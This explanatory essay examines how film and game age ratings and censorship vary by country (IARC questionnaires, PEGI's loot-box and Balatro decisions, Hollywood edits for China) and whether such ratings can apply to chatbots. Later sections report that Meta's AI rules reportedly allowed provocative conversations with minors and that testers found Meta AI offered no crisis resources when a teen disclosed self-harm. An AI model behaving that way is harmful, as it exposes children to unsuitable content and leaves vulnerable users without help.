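Suppose a game has 5 million potential buyers outside the strict country, and each sale earns the publisher €30. Selling one edited version everywhere adds no maintenance costs. Keeping the original for other countries means testing a second version for each of ten updates, at €20,000 per update, or €200,000 in total. The better choice depends on how many of those buyers the edit would drive away.

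| Edit | Foreign buyers lost with one version | Income lost | Extra cost of two versions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a drug | 0.1%, or 5,000 | €150,000 | €200,000 | One version |
| Remove the game's main villains | 1%, or 50,000 | €1.5 million | €200,000 | Two versions |

The invented figures leave out reputation, but they help explain why *Wolfenstein II* kept its swastikas outside Germany while *Fallout 3* dropped morphine everywhere. They also show a weakness in leaving the decision to publishers. The first edit is worth making everywhere for the publisher, even though 5,000 people dislike it enough not to buy the game and many more buyers may be mildly annoyed.

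A local version works only if people mostly use it instead of a foreign one. Cinemas make this easy, because a viewer in Belfast can't download the Dublin print of *Ali G*. Digital shops can block foreign versions, as Bethesda did in Germany, but players can import discs or disguise their location. These workarounds don't necessarily trouble the publisher, which has obeyed the local rule while determined adults still get the original. They are more troubling for a board that wants to protect children, since a fourteen-year-old may know better than his parents how to disguise his location.

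### Hollywood and the Chinese market

Mainland China has no age ratings for films. The authorities approve a film for everyone or keep it out of cinemas, so a studio can't accept an adults-only rating and release the film uncut. The censors also consider politics and the country's image, which Western rating boards mostly ignore. A studio hoping to recover the cost of an expensive film will find the censors' objections hard to ignore because the Chinese audience is so large.

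Some changes affect only the Chinese version. The version of *Bohemian Rhapsody*, a film about the singer Freddie Mercury, that opened in China in 2019 lacked scenes about his sexuality and his having AIDS. In 2022, viewers who streamed *Fight Club* in China read in a caption that the police had stopped the plot, instead of seeing buildings explode as in the original ending. After widespread mockery, the streaming service restored most of the missing footage within weeks. The evidence for these changes is strong because people could compare the versions with the originals.

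Changes to the worldwide version are harder to trace. The clearest evidence comes from emails that hackers stole from Sony in 2014. Reuters reported the following year that executives had dropped a scene from the comedy *Pixels* in which aliens blast a hole in the Great Wall of China. One executive recommended changing every version, because bloggers would otherwise compare them and accuse the studio of pacifying China. Sony could easily have kept the wall intact for Chinese audiences alone, so the risk of embarrassment was a much stronger reason for a single version than the cost of making two.

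*Red Dawn* (2012) was filmed as a Chinese invasion of the United States, but its makers then digitally changed the flags and insignia to make the invaders North Korean. The Los Angeles Times reported that this cost less than $1 million. The change also made the invasion considerably less plausible.

The campaign group PEN America argued in *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020) that studios now censor themselves for China before anyone asks. That is plausible, but much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and scenes that were never written leave no record. Studios also change villains and locations for creative reasons, so a researcher needs an email, a witness or an earlier version of the script to show that China caused a change.

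This influence can also be reversed. A 2019 trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick* showed the hero's jacket without the Taiwanese and Japanese flags it had in the original film, but the flags were back in the finished film, released in 2022. By then, a Chinese company had reportedly withdrawn its investment, and American studios were finding it harder to get films into China. A studio that expects to earn little in a market has less reason to follow that market's rules in the versions it releases elsewhere.

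### What if a new version costs almost nothing?

Separate versions keep one country's rules from limiting what people elsewhere can choose, but somebody has to maintain them. A single version is cheaper but applies the strictest rule everywhere. Generative AI seems to avoid this trade-off, because a model writes each answer when someone asks for it. A developer can add a sentence to the model's instructions for users in Japan instead of redrawing a corpse for them.

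This removes much of the work that pushed Bohemia towards one version, but developers still have to test the model under each country's rules. If a developer tests 500 requests under the rules of each of 40 countries, every new model produces 20,000 answers to check. Software can do most of the checking, but people still have to look at the failures and understand the local rule well enough to correct them.

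Developers can easily vary a model's instructions by country. But if a developer leaves a subject out of the training data or trains the model to refuse to discuss it, the change affects users everywhere, and a local instruction may not reliably reverse it. A developer that wants to keep one country's rule local should therefore apply it as late as possible, through instructions or filters.

Some reasons for keeping a single version are unrelated to production costs. Colleagues in Sydney and Prague may work on the same story with the same chatbot, so separate versions could cause a problem like the one Bohemia had with shared servers. A company may also prefer one cautious rule because, like Sony, it fears how journalists would report on two different ones.

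If AI developers can easily vary their rules by country, the strictest rule would spread less, but governments might impose more strict rules. The makers of *The Callisto Protocol* could point to the damage that a Japanese edit would do to their game. An AI developer has a weaker excuse when a government demands a change, because compliance may take one sentence and leave users in other countries unaffected.

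Users would also find these changes harder to notice in a chatbot's answers than in a film. Film fans find cuts by playing two discs side by side, because they know the discs should match. A chatbot's answers vary even without local rules, so a user can't tell whether a missing paragraph reflects a local rule or chance. A developer could copy the BBFC and publish a short note for each country, stating what it had changed, which law or authority required the change, and what the model would otherwise have written.

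## How can one questionnaire produce a different rating for each country?

A small studio with a new mobile game can't send it to a rating board in every country, and the boards couldn't cope if every studio tried. PEGI used to issue about 1,500 game licences a year and now issues that many a day, according to briefing notes from Better Internet for Kids. In 2013, the game raters for Brazil, North America, Germany and most of the rest of Europe launched the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). It uses the answers to one questionnaire to give a downloadable game or app a separate rating for each region.

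### From answers to ratings

A developer fills in the questionnaire while submitting a game to a participating store, such as Google Play or Nintendo's eShop. The questions cover content such as violence, swearing, sex and gambling, and features such as purchases and chat. According to IARC's *FAQs*, a developer whose game has little of this content and few of these features can finish in a few minutes. The questionnaire is free for developers because the stores pay a licence fee.

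Each authority has its own algorithm, which applies that authority's standards to the developer's answers to produce a rating. The authorities write the questions together. The developer receives the ratings immediately, along with a certificate number that other participating stores accept, and so normally answers the questions only once.

The store then shows each customer the age rating and content descriptors for their region. Notices about features such as chat or random purchases are the same everywhere.

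The authorities monitor ratings after they are issued and send corrections to stores electronically, which would be impossible with a printed box. A developer who disagrees with a rating can ask an authority to check it, and may have to send video or a copy of the game. Stores can add their own rules. On Xbox, for example, Microsoft requires developers to answer the questionnaire again if a game's content changes, and a rating obtained directly from a board replaces the automatic one.

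IARC puts the total at more than 19 million games and apps from over 3 million developers. Google Play accounts for much of the growth. According to IARC's history of the system, ESRB's president, Patricia Vance, said that ESRB rated more games on Google's first day than in its entire history until then.

Nine authorities now take part. Authorities from Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have joined the original four, but Japan's CERO and mainland China have not. According to ESRB, the system also produces a generic rating for the rest of the world. Apple's store uses its own questionnaire, and Steam doesn't require IARC ratings. Roblox, where users publish millions of their own games, announced in 2025 that it would join and was still preparing to in June 2026.

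The ratings can have legal force. According to heise online's *Self-regulation*, the German states have recognised them, so a store that uses IARC can meet its labelling duty under German law. The same article reports that USK issues over a million ratings a year this way. If a person spent ten minutes on each one, USK would need about a hundred full-time staff to do the checking. USK's *Games and apps in the IARC system* (2019) adds that these ratings don't cover questions of criminal law, so they don't show whether a game may lawfully include a swastika.

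### An invented example

Suppose a studio submits a game with fantasy enemies, mild blood and one strong swear word. Countries A and B are invented, and so are the ages in the table. In both countries, the game gets the highest age that any of its answers triggers:

rating = max(age for enemies, age for blood, age for swearing)

| Developer's answer | Minimum age in Country A | Minimum age in Country B |
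|---|---|---|
| Fights with fantasy enemies | 6 | 6 |
| Mild blood | 12 | 9 |
| One strong swear word | 9 | 15 |
| **Rating** | **12, for violence** | **15, for bad language** |

The description in the first column is the same for both countries, and only the thresholds differ. If the studio mutes the swear word, the rating in Country B falls to 9, while the rating in Country A stays at 12. If the studio removes the blood instead, the rating in Country A falls to 9 and the rating in Country B stays at 15.

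Now suppose the studio forgets to mention the swear word. Country A's rating is still correct, but in Country B the game goes on sale to nine-year-olds when it should be rated 15.

Country B might also decide that 15 is too strict for a single swear word. It can change one cell of its table to 12 and re-rate every game whose developer gave that answer, without contacting the developers.

Real tables are longer, and some entries depend on a combination of answers, but they work the same way. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) gives the example of *Guns of Glory*, a mobile strategy game. Google Play listed it for ages 10 and over in the United States and 7 and over in Denmark. In both countries it carried the same notice about loot boxes, which are purchases whose contents the player learns only after paying.

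Australia changed its thresholds in September 2024. Under Australian Classification's *New mandatory classifications for gambling-like content in video games*, a game with paid loot boxes must get at least an M, and one with simulated gambling must get an R 18+. The questionnaire could stay much the same, because the main change was to the rating that a "yes" produces. To answer it, developers need to know what counts as simulated gambling, which Australian Classification defines by five conditions: the player takes part, the activity resembles a real age-restricted betting service, it requires a stake, chance affects the outcome, and the player can lose the stake. A slot machine that only appears in the background doesn't count.

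A rating body can apply a new threshold to old games only if someone recorded the relevant fact about them. In October 2026, PEGI began raising the ratings of existing download-only games with loot boxes to 16, including *Pokémon Go* and the *EA Sports FC* football games, as VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reported. It couldn't do the same for games that press players to return every day, because its database had no information about that feature. This is a reason to ask about some features before any country has a rule on them.

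### Who fills in the form?

Kijkwijzer, the Dutch rating system for film and television, has used a questionnaire since 2001. NICAM, which also checks games for PEGI, runs it. Film distributors and broadcasters train some of their own staff as coders, who watch each production and answer the questions, and software calculates the age rating from their answers. The coders know the whole film, which gives them an advantage over a developer who hurries through a form, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

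NICAM and the BBFC adapted this approach in You Rate It, a tool for rating videos that people upload to the internet. The uploader or the viewers answer a few questions, and the tool returns a rating for each country. Viewers have less reason than the uploader to play down the content, but a group of them could give false answers to get a video restricted.

Netflix employees tag what happens in each programme, and software converts the tags into local ratings. The BBFC audits the results in Britain. In Australia, the Classification Board monitors ratings from Netflix's tool and from tools run by Amazon, IARC and Spherex. Australian Classification's *Classification 25–26 corporate plan on a page* lists inconsistent ratings by the industry among the board's main risks.

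It is hard to tell how often such tools agree with human raters. Australian Classification's *Classification Board and Classification Review Board Annual Reports 2024–25* include charts of how many ratings the board revoked for each tool, but revocations measure agreement only if the board chooses what to check at random. Suppose a tool rates 10,000 programmes, and the board checks 200 and finds 10 wrong. If the 200 were a random sample, about 500 of the 10,000 ratings are probably wrong. If they came from complaints, the board has learned very little about the other 9,800. Checking complaints is still a good way to find serious mistakes, so a board needs to check both complaints and a random sample.

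### When the description is wrong

Even a board that watches footage can describe a game incompletely. For a 2004 study, the Harvard researchers Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson played 81 games with ESRB's Teen rating. In 48% of them, they found content that could have earned a descriptor but hadn't. ESRB doesn't promise a complete list, so these omissions weren't all errors, but parents who relied on the descriptors wouldn't have known about that content.

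PEGI's published cases include clearer mistakes. *Stardew Valley*, a farming game, was rated PEGI 7 until 2020, when a review found undisclosed playable blackjack and slot machines and PEGI raised the rating to 12. In 2023, PEGI fined the publishers of *Diablo Immortal* and an edition of *Hunt: Showdown* €5,000 each for failing to disclose paid random items. The fines were tiny for a large publisher, but both companies also had to correct their store pages and marketing.

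The highest reported error rates come from mobile games. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) describes an audit of the top 100 games on Google Play and the top 100 on Apple's app store in Australia, a year after the new gambling rules took effect. The audit found the wrong age label on 48% of the Google Play games and 20% of the Apple ones. The maximum penalty is about $6,000, and some of these games earn millions of dollars a day.

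The rules applied only to games released or changed since September 2024. This exemption for older games may cover few of the most popular ones, however, because their developers update them constantly. Australian Classification warns that even adding new rewards to an existing loot box may mean a game needs a new rating. The study had not yet been peer reviewed when its researchers described it in Pearls and Irritations' *Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*.

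The percentages also don't show what went wrong. Some developers may have wrongly answered "no". Others may have answered correctly years ago and never returned to the form after adding loot boxes. A larger fine might deter the first group, but a reminder with every update would probably work better for the second.

The researchers also examined Australia's 31 highest-earning mobile games and found that only one listed the same age in both stores, its privacy policy and its terms of service. More than half listed four different ages. Some of these differences are legitimate, because a privacy policy may base its age on data-protection law rather than the game's content, but they can still confuse a parent who sees 4+ in one place and 18+ in another.

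Sometimes nobody has asked the developer about a feature in the game. Xiao found that 71% of popular Google Play games already known to contain loot boxes lacked the notice about them. IARC's policy required the notice only for games submitted after February 2022, so many of the developers may have answered every question truthfully and still left parents without the information.

Xiao found the same problem when he compared ESRB with PEGI. Of the games that at least one board had labelled for loot boxes, 60.6% lacked the other board's label. By a method he considered fairer, the figure was 16.1%. Most mismatches arose because PEGI had gone back and labelled older games and ESRB had refused to. He identified only five cases in which a board had missed loot boxes it should have found, and the boards admitted two of them.

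### When two ratings differ without an error

Differences between countries can look like errors too. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (Sun et al., 2023) compared five authorities' ratings of 9,453 apps and found inconsistencies in 19.25% of the apps. The paper suggests that the authorities may have different rules for sensitive content. IARC exists partly to produce such differences, but later researchers have cited the figure as a sign that ratings are unreliable. The American and Danish ratings of *Guns of Glory* would presumably count as inconsistent, although both could be correct. To estimate the error rate, researchers would have to compare each description with the app itself.

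Different ratings for the same game within one country are harder to excuse. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) found that in Australia, *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R 18+ on Android but 15+ on Apple's store. The Android rating cited simulated gambling and in-game purchases, while Apple's label cited sexual content, alcohol, tobacco and mature themes, among other things. The developer may have answered both questionnaires honestly, since they cover different topics and the stores have different thresholds, but an Australian family with an iPhone and an Android tablet has no way of knowing that.

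### Could software check the description?

People can't play millions of games, so several researchers have tried training AI models to find the ones with suspicious ratings. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the icons, screenshots, descriptions and Australian ratings of popular Google Play games. Among less popular games, the model identified 71 with possible violations, about 17% of those the researchers verified. It also found 32 whose presentation seemed likely to attract an unsuitable audience. Nine of the games had Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which is supposed to mean specialists have reviewed them.

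Google had since removed 34.5% of the games that the model flagged, compared with 27% of those the model classified as correctly rated. This difference only weakly supports the model, because games leave a store for many reasons.

The researchers assumed that most popular games are rated correctly. A model trained this way can detect a game rated differently from its competitors, but it will also learn any mistake that most developers make. The model also learned to predict the Australian age rating directly, from data collected in 2023. Part of what it learned went out of date when Australia changed its rules on loot boxes in 2024.

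The 2026 model, QwenSafe, avoids that problem by predicting content descriptors instead of an age. It checks for twelve kinds of content on Apple's list, so a country could change its thresholds without anyone retraining the model. Denipitiyage and her co-authors measured recall, the share of apps with a given kind of content that the model correctly identifies. QwenSafe's recall was more than double that of the model it was built on, but only 2.1% higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model from 2025. A developer might therefore get similar results from a good general model without special training.

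Both models use only what the publisher puts on the store page. A screenshot may show blood or a casino, but it won't reveal a swear word twenty hours into the game. The researchers also treated Apple's labels as the correct answers because Apple's staff review apps by hand. Yet the Sydney audit found that a fifth of Apple's top games had the wrong age rating. For now, such models are probably more useful for choosing which games a person should check than for replacing that person.

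### *Balatro*: the right description, the wrong threshold

*Balatro* is a card game in which players score points with poker hands and collect jokers that change the scoring. Players don't bet, and there is nothing to buy in the game. PEGI still raised its age rating from 3 to 18 soon after its release in early 2024. PEGI said that players learned skills that "could be transferred to a real-life game of poker", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Balatro finally escapes its silly 18 age rating*.

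Under PEGI's criteria at the time, any game that taught or glamorised simulated gambling was automatically rated 18. The publisher of *Balatro* appealed, and PEGI's Complaints Board lowered the game's rating to 12 in February 2025 (Kerr, 2025, *Balatro's contentious PEGI 18 rating has been amended*). The board accepted that the description was right, since the game explains poker hands, but decided that "mitigating fantastical elements" justified the lower age. *Luck Be a Landlord*, a game built around a slot machine, also went from 18 to 12, because it taught no gambling skills that a player could use elsewhere.

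Germany had reached the same result for *Balatro* without an appeal. Steininger's *Gambling mechanics in games* reports that USK had given it a 12 in April 2024, with a descriptor warning of the gambling theme. Parents who dislike poker could act on the descriptor, and others could ignore it.

*Balatro*'s developer, who uses the name LocalThunk, was more annoyed about other games' ratings than about his own. *EA Sports FC 25* sold random packs of players for real money and was rated PEGI 3. Since PEGI changed its criteria, *Balatro* is rated 12 and the football series 16, which reverses their order. Both games do much the same things as before, but PEGI now weighs those things differently.

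Appeals correct ratings only for games whose publishers appeal. In 2022, the publisher of *80 Days* and *Overboard!* had also argued that the context of the gambling in its games justified a rating below 18. It lost because the committee found that players learned the rules of a casino game. After the *Balatro* appeal, PEGI promised more detailed gambling criteria, and by June 2026 it had overhauled its criteria. This change matters more than the *Balatro* decision because most small developers never appeal. PEGI lists only 37 disputed ratings from 2004 to 2022. It lowered 15, raised 5 and left 17 unchanged.

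Before a board can repair a rating, it has to find out which part of the process failed:

| What went wrong | Example | Repair | Which games change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer left something out | *Stardew Valley* | Correct the answer | That game |
| Nobody asked | Older games with loot boxes | Put the question to existing developers | Any game whose developer now answers "yes" |
| The threshold was wrong | *Balatro* | Change the table | Every game with the same answers |

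If PEGI had blamed *Balatro*'s rating on a wrong description of the game, it might have recorded that the game didn't teach poker hands. That would have corrected the rating by making the record false, and the next card game would have had the same problem.

Changing the threshold alone wouldn't have been enough either. If PEGI had lowered the age for teaching gambling from 18 to 12, a realistic poker trainer would have been rated 12 too. PEGI also needed a new question to distinguish a fantastical card game from a casino simulation.

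### Describe once, decide locally

An AI developer could separate describing an answer from deciding whether it is acceptable in the same way. Software would first describe a draft answer using a fixed list: how much injury it shows, whether anyone swears at another person, and whether it contains instructions that work in real life. A table for the user's country or age group would then determine whether an answer with that description is acceptable. Other designs have a model read a written policy and judge the answer in one step, but when the judgment is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the model misread the answer or misapplied the policy.

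The separation would also reduce testing. Instead of checking the answers to 500 requests under the rules of each of 40 countries, people could check 500 descriptions and 40 tables, and software could do the rest. People would still have to check any answers that the model rewrites for a stricter country.

It might also help with the French film ratings that language models predicted badly. A researcher could have the same models only describe the films, fit a table to the French board's past decisions, and see whether the predictions improve. If they do, the models could describe the films well enough, but their earlier predictions used the wrong thresholds for France.

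A questionnaire misses any context it doesn't ask about. If the form only counts strong swear words, *The King's Speech* looks much like a film about a violent bully. A question about whether characters swear at each other would separate the two, but nobody drafting a form would have thought to ask about speech therapy. The BBFC's staff could take it into account because they had watched the scene.

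PEGI has sometimes refused to consider context when applying its criteria. In 2021, Riot Games appealed against the 16 rating for *Ruined King*, arguing that the context made an execution-style killing suitable for younger players. The committee replied that context is "not a factor". Four years later, PEGI did take the fantastical setting of *Balatro* into account. The rules may have needed that flexibility, but Riot could fairly ask why its own argument had failed.

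More questions would capture more context, but developers would take longer to answer them and make more mistakes. IARC's rating checks are a sensible compromise because a developer can explain in its own words what the form missed, and an authority considers the explanation. An AI company could likewise consider writers' explanations when its software blocks a scene. If many writers gave the same explanation, the company would know which question to add next.

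## Can film and game ratings be applied to a chatbot?

In October 2025, Meta, Instagram's owner, announced that PG-13 would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. Users under 18 would start in the new setting and need a parent's permission to leave it. The standard also covered Meta's chatbots, which should not give teenagers answers that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie" (Ortutay, *Instagram says it will limit teens to PG-13 content by default*).

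The Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film ratings and owns the PG-13 trademark, objected the same day. It said Meta hadn't contacted it before the announcement. The dispute was partly about the trademark, but it also tested how much of a film rating makes sense outside a cinema.

### Whose PG-13?

Two weeks later, the association's lawyers sent Meta a letter calling its claim "literally false and highly misleading", according to the law firm Finnegan's notice, *Motion Picture Trade Group Pans Instagram's Use of "PG-13"* (2025). The letter demanded that Meta dissociate both its teen accounts and its AI tools from the ratings, according to Ortutay's later report, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (2025).

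The association's main argument was about procedure. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*, the association explained that a group of parents watches each film to the end and weighs its content in context. Because Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated tools, the association argued that Meta could not be using PG-13 as a guide at all. It also worried that if Meta's software let something unpleasant through, parents might start to doubt the film ratings as well.

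Meta replied that it had found parents learned little from the term "age-appropriate", so it chose PG-13 because they already knew what it meant. In a survey of 1,000 American parents that Meta commissioned, 90% said the comparison made it easier to understand what their teenager would probably see. Meta said it had never claimed that the association rated anything on Instagram. It also relied on nominative fair use, a defence that allows a company to use someone else's trademark to refer to the owner's product.

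The survey shows that parents felt better informed, but not whether they were. Meta could have tested this by showing parents some posts, asking which ones the setting would allow, and counting how often they were right.

By late December, Meta had replaced "guided by PG-13" with "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association met a mediator in February and announced an agreement on 31 March 2026. According to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to use the term "PG-13" substantially less and to add a disclaimer that the association neither rates content on Instagram nor endorses Meta's settings. Meta kept the settings, and no court decided whether its use of the label had been fair.

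Both sides were partly right. A studio follows the published criteria when it trims a fight scene to get a PG-13 before any rater has seen the film, so Meta could follow them too. But parents also know from a film's label that other parents have watched it, and Meta couldn't offer that assurance.

### What the standard meant on Instagram

CARA's limit on the F-word was hard to apply even to short videos, because a film may last two hours and an Instagram clip only a few seconds. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026) reports that Instagram considered whether to allow one F-word per clip or completely hide clips that contained the word. It decided to leave them visible but not recommend them to teenagers.

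Instagram also stopped recommending "risky stunts" to teenagers. A PG-13 film can show Tom Cruise riding a motorcycle off a cliff, but parents worry more about an amateur trick that a teenager might try at home. The BBFC shares this concern about behaviour that viewers could copy.

In other ways, Instagram was already stricter than the film standard, hiding near-nudity, suggestive poses and violence that a PG-13 film can include. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), Instagram also planned to block search results for words such as "alcohol" and "gore". A single word doesn't show whether a teenager wants party videos or help with a biology project, so this block ignores the context that a film rater would consider.

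Meta collected more than 3 million ratings of real posts from parents to refine its rules. In September 2025, just before the launch, it asked American and British parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2% of those posts drew objections from a majority of parents. A teenager who scrolls past 200 posts a day could still see up to four of them, and the figure excludes any post that only a minority objected to, even if that minority was 45%. It also doesn't cover the behavior of Meta's chatbots.

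### Why the AI characters needed other rules

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and a range of AI characters with invented personalities. The characters were already controversial when Meta announced new controls for parents. In August 2025, Reuters had reported that Meta's AI rules allowed provocative conversations with minors (Carrier Management, 2025).

According to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), teenagers could talk to only a limited group of AI characters, about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies but not romance. The company had also designed the characters not to encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

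A PG-13 rating allows romance, as in *The Notebook*, a love story with some sexuality. But a fourteen-year-old watching that film sees two other people fall in love, whereas a romantic chatbot would speak to him as his girlfriend. The conversation could be unsuitable even if every line were mild enough for the film. Meta therefore needed a separate rule, because a standard for what appears on a screen doesn't cover what relationship a chatbot should have with a child.

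In January 2026, Meta went further and announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* says teenagers can still use the assistant, but it won't take part in romantic or sexual conversations. According to the page, the film comparison refers to stricter guidelines on subjects such as profanity and risky stunts. The most important protections for teenagers in private conversations therefore have little to do with PG-13.

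### No finished work, and a second author

A chatbot has no finished version for raters to review. They could read a sample of past conversations and estimate how often the model gives unsuitable answers, but they couldn't tell a parent what a particular child will read.

The user also helps to write each conversation. A game player can act in unexpected ways, but only with the weapons, places and characters the game's makers supplied, whereas a chatbot user can bring up a subject nobody at the company thought about. The *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, distinguishes between a model producing harmful material without being asked, a user deliberately asking for it, and a service built to produce it. A children's rating should probably give most weight to unprompted failures, because they can reach children who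 weren't looking for anything unsuitable. But it can't ignore the other two cases, since some teenagers will ask for harmful material.

Long conversations make ratings harder to apply. Suppose a twelve-year-old asks for a ghost story and then says "make it scarier" twenty times. Each version may be only slightly stronger than the one before, so a check against the previous version finds little wrong. By the end, the story may be far too gruesome for the child. The check should instead compare each version with the limit for the child's age.

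A low failure rate also adds up. If a model gives an unsuitable answer once in 1,000 replies, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* replies is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A teenager who receives 200 replies a week has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one unsuitable reply that week, and should expect about ten over a year. Real failures probably aren't independent, because a user who finds a way round the rules can use it again. Most teenagers might therefore see none, while a few see dozens.

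Even the limit of one F-word loses its meaning, because any unit the company applies it to will be arbitrary. A limit per reply would allow sixty F-words in a conversation with sixty replies, and a user could get around a limit per conversation by starting a new one.

### What parents can't see

Parents can watch a film before their child does, or watch it with them. They can't preview a conversation with a chatbot, and it usually happens in private. As a partial substitute, Meta lets parents who use its supervision tools see up to ten topics their teenager has raised with its assistant in the past week. Meta extended this feature to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

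These topics resemble content descriptors, except that they arrive after the conversation. They are also very broad. "Relationships" covers both a question about a friend who doesn't get on with his siblings and a question about interactions with AI. The parent sees every subject listed under that heading, whichever one the teenager raised. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), a topic appears even if the assistant refused to answer, so its appearance doesn't show whether the protections worked.

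More detail would help a worried parent, but it could also expose a teenager who asked about something private, such as his sexuality. A film descriptor doesn't create this problem because it reveals nothing about the viewer.

A chatbot can also fail by leaving something out. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that also rates films and television, tested Meta's assistant with accounts registered to teenagers. Its report, *Meta AI*, says that when testers disclosed active self-harm, the assistant offered no safety response or crisis resources. The organisation judged the risk unacceptable and recommended that nobody under 18 use the product. A rater who looked only for violence, sex and swearing could have found nothing wrong with those answers. However, the findings apply to the version tested, and Meta has changed its protections for teenagers since the film dispute began.

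Chatbots have too many conversations to rate by CARA's method, in which at least five of its ten raters must watch each film. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and each takes five minutes to read. For five people to read each one, the company would need about 52,000 readers working eight hours a day.

### How PEGI rates what a game does

Game rating boards have faced part of this problem for years. An online game changes after release, and its players talk to strangers whose words no board can rate in advance. PEGI estimates that platforms where users publish their own games hold several million titles, many of them by amateurs. It has most recently responded by rating more of a game's features, which the developer controls, as well as its content.

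On 1 June 2026, PEGI began applying four new groups of criteria to newly submitted games. The minimum ages in the table come from the law firm Bird & Bird, and the last column gives invented examples of similar chatbot features.

| Feature of the game | Minimum rating | What can change it | Similar feature in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12 | 7 if spending is off by default | A discount on extra messages that ends tonight |
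| Paid random items | 16 by default | 18 for some social casinos | Paying for a companion picked at random |
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 | 12 if players lose something by staying away | A companion that turns cold after a missed day |
| Communication with no restrictions | 18 | The 18 applies when there is no way to block or report people | No way to report an answer or block a character |

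Games that require players to use tradeable blockchain tokens also get an 18.

These criteria give a publisher something specific to change. A studio can sell limited-time offers and still get a 7 rating if spending is off until a parent turns it on. Defaults matter because some parents do little to manage their child's play. In PEGI's survey, 15% said they didn't regulate online interactions in games at all. About half of parents wanted the final say over restrictions, and another 23% would accept an outside body's decisions if they could override them. Only 11% would accept decisions they couldn't override.

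Features are also much easier to check than conversations. An inspector can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot sells random items or has a button for reporting an answer, and the result will usually be the same for every user. But if a companion chatbot punishes users for staying away, that could take several days to appear.

PEGI's criteria deal with spending, habits and contact with other people, so they would miss a companion chatbot that acts as a child's girlfriend but is free, has a report button and doesn't press the user to return at set times. To rate chatbots, a board would need to add questions about relationships, such as whether the chatbot claims to love the user or discourages the user from talking to family.

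### How many German games moved up?

Germany's USK has taken similar features into account since January 2023, and PEGI worked closely with it on the new criteria. Accounts differ on how many games in Germany received a higher age rating as a result. Steininger wrote in the trade publication GamesMarket that about one-third of all games did, while another law firm, Lewis Silkin, wrote that one in three of the affected games did.

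Bird & Bird quotes USK's managing director, Elisabeth Secker, as saying that at least one new criterion applied to about 30% of the games submitted and that about a third of those got a higher rating. *Entertainment Software Self-Regulation Body*, a page by the industry association game, gives nearly the same figures for 2024. Of every 100 games, about 30 had features covered by the new criteria, and about ten of those got a higher rating. The other 20 already had sufficient parental controls.

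That still shows the criteria made a difference, though to far fewer than a third of all games. Secker called the change successful because its effect on ratings was "visible and impactful", but this doesn't show whether children are safer, since a higher rating protects a child only if parents or shops act on it. The figures also don't show how many of the 20 games added their controls because of the new criteria. If many did, the criteria could have affected game design more than ratings.

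USK's list of risks is longer than PEGI's. According to Steininger, it includes excessive use, problematic advertising, shopping suggestions unsuitable for a player's age, and passing data to third parties. Data sharing could matter even more for a chatbot, because a teenager may tell it things he would never type into a football game.

### Australia applies its film categories to AI companions

Australia's online safety codes apply the country's classification categories to AI companions. The industry drafted the codes, and the regulator, eSafety, registered them. Those covering chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

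The codes restrict children's access to material that the Classification Board has rated R 18+ or X 18+, or would probably rate that way. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) says material that isn't a film, game or publication should be treated like a comparable film. A chatbot company therefore has to predict how the board would rate material the board will never see. The company can use the board's published guidelines and past decisions, but those contain few examples of a character talking directly to one child.

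A feature inside a social media or messaging service is defined as a companion if it uses machine learning to let users produce material, can produce restricted material without adequate controls, and is designed to simulate a personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. An assistant designed for work tasks doesn't count. The industry's early drafts didn't extend the companion rules to these services, and eSafety pressed the industry to strengthen them.

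A separate code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), covers standalone chatbots. Under this code, if a chatbot could produce restricted material, its provider assesses the risk that children will use it to generate each of five kinds: pornography, other high-impact sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. Each kind gets its own risk tier, so a horror role-play service could be in the highest tier for violence and the lowest for pornography. Separate tiers are more useful than a single age rating for the whole service because they show the provider which safeguards it needs.

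A provider stays outside the high-impact category if its controls make the risk "immaterial". According to the regulator's guidance, the consequences of generating such material are almost always significant, so the likelihood has to be very low. The guidance gives no figure. If a service has a million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means ten failures a day, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether that is low enough.

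The guidance also notes that interactivity can increase the impact of material under the classification scheme, and it treats "virtual girlfriend" apps as more likely to be high-risk. Interactivity, a context factor that raters developed for films and games, therefore still applies to chatbots and makes their assessment stricter.

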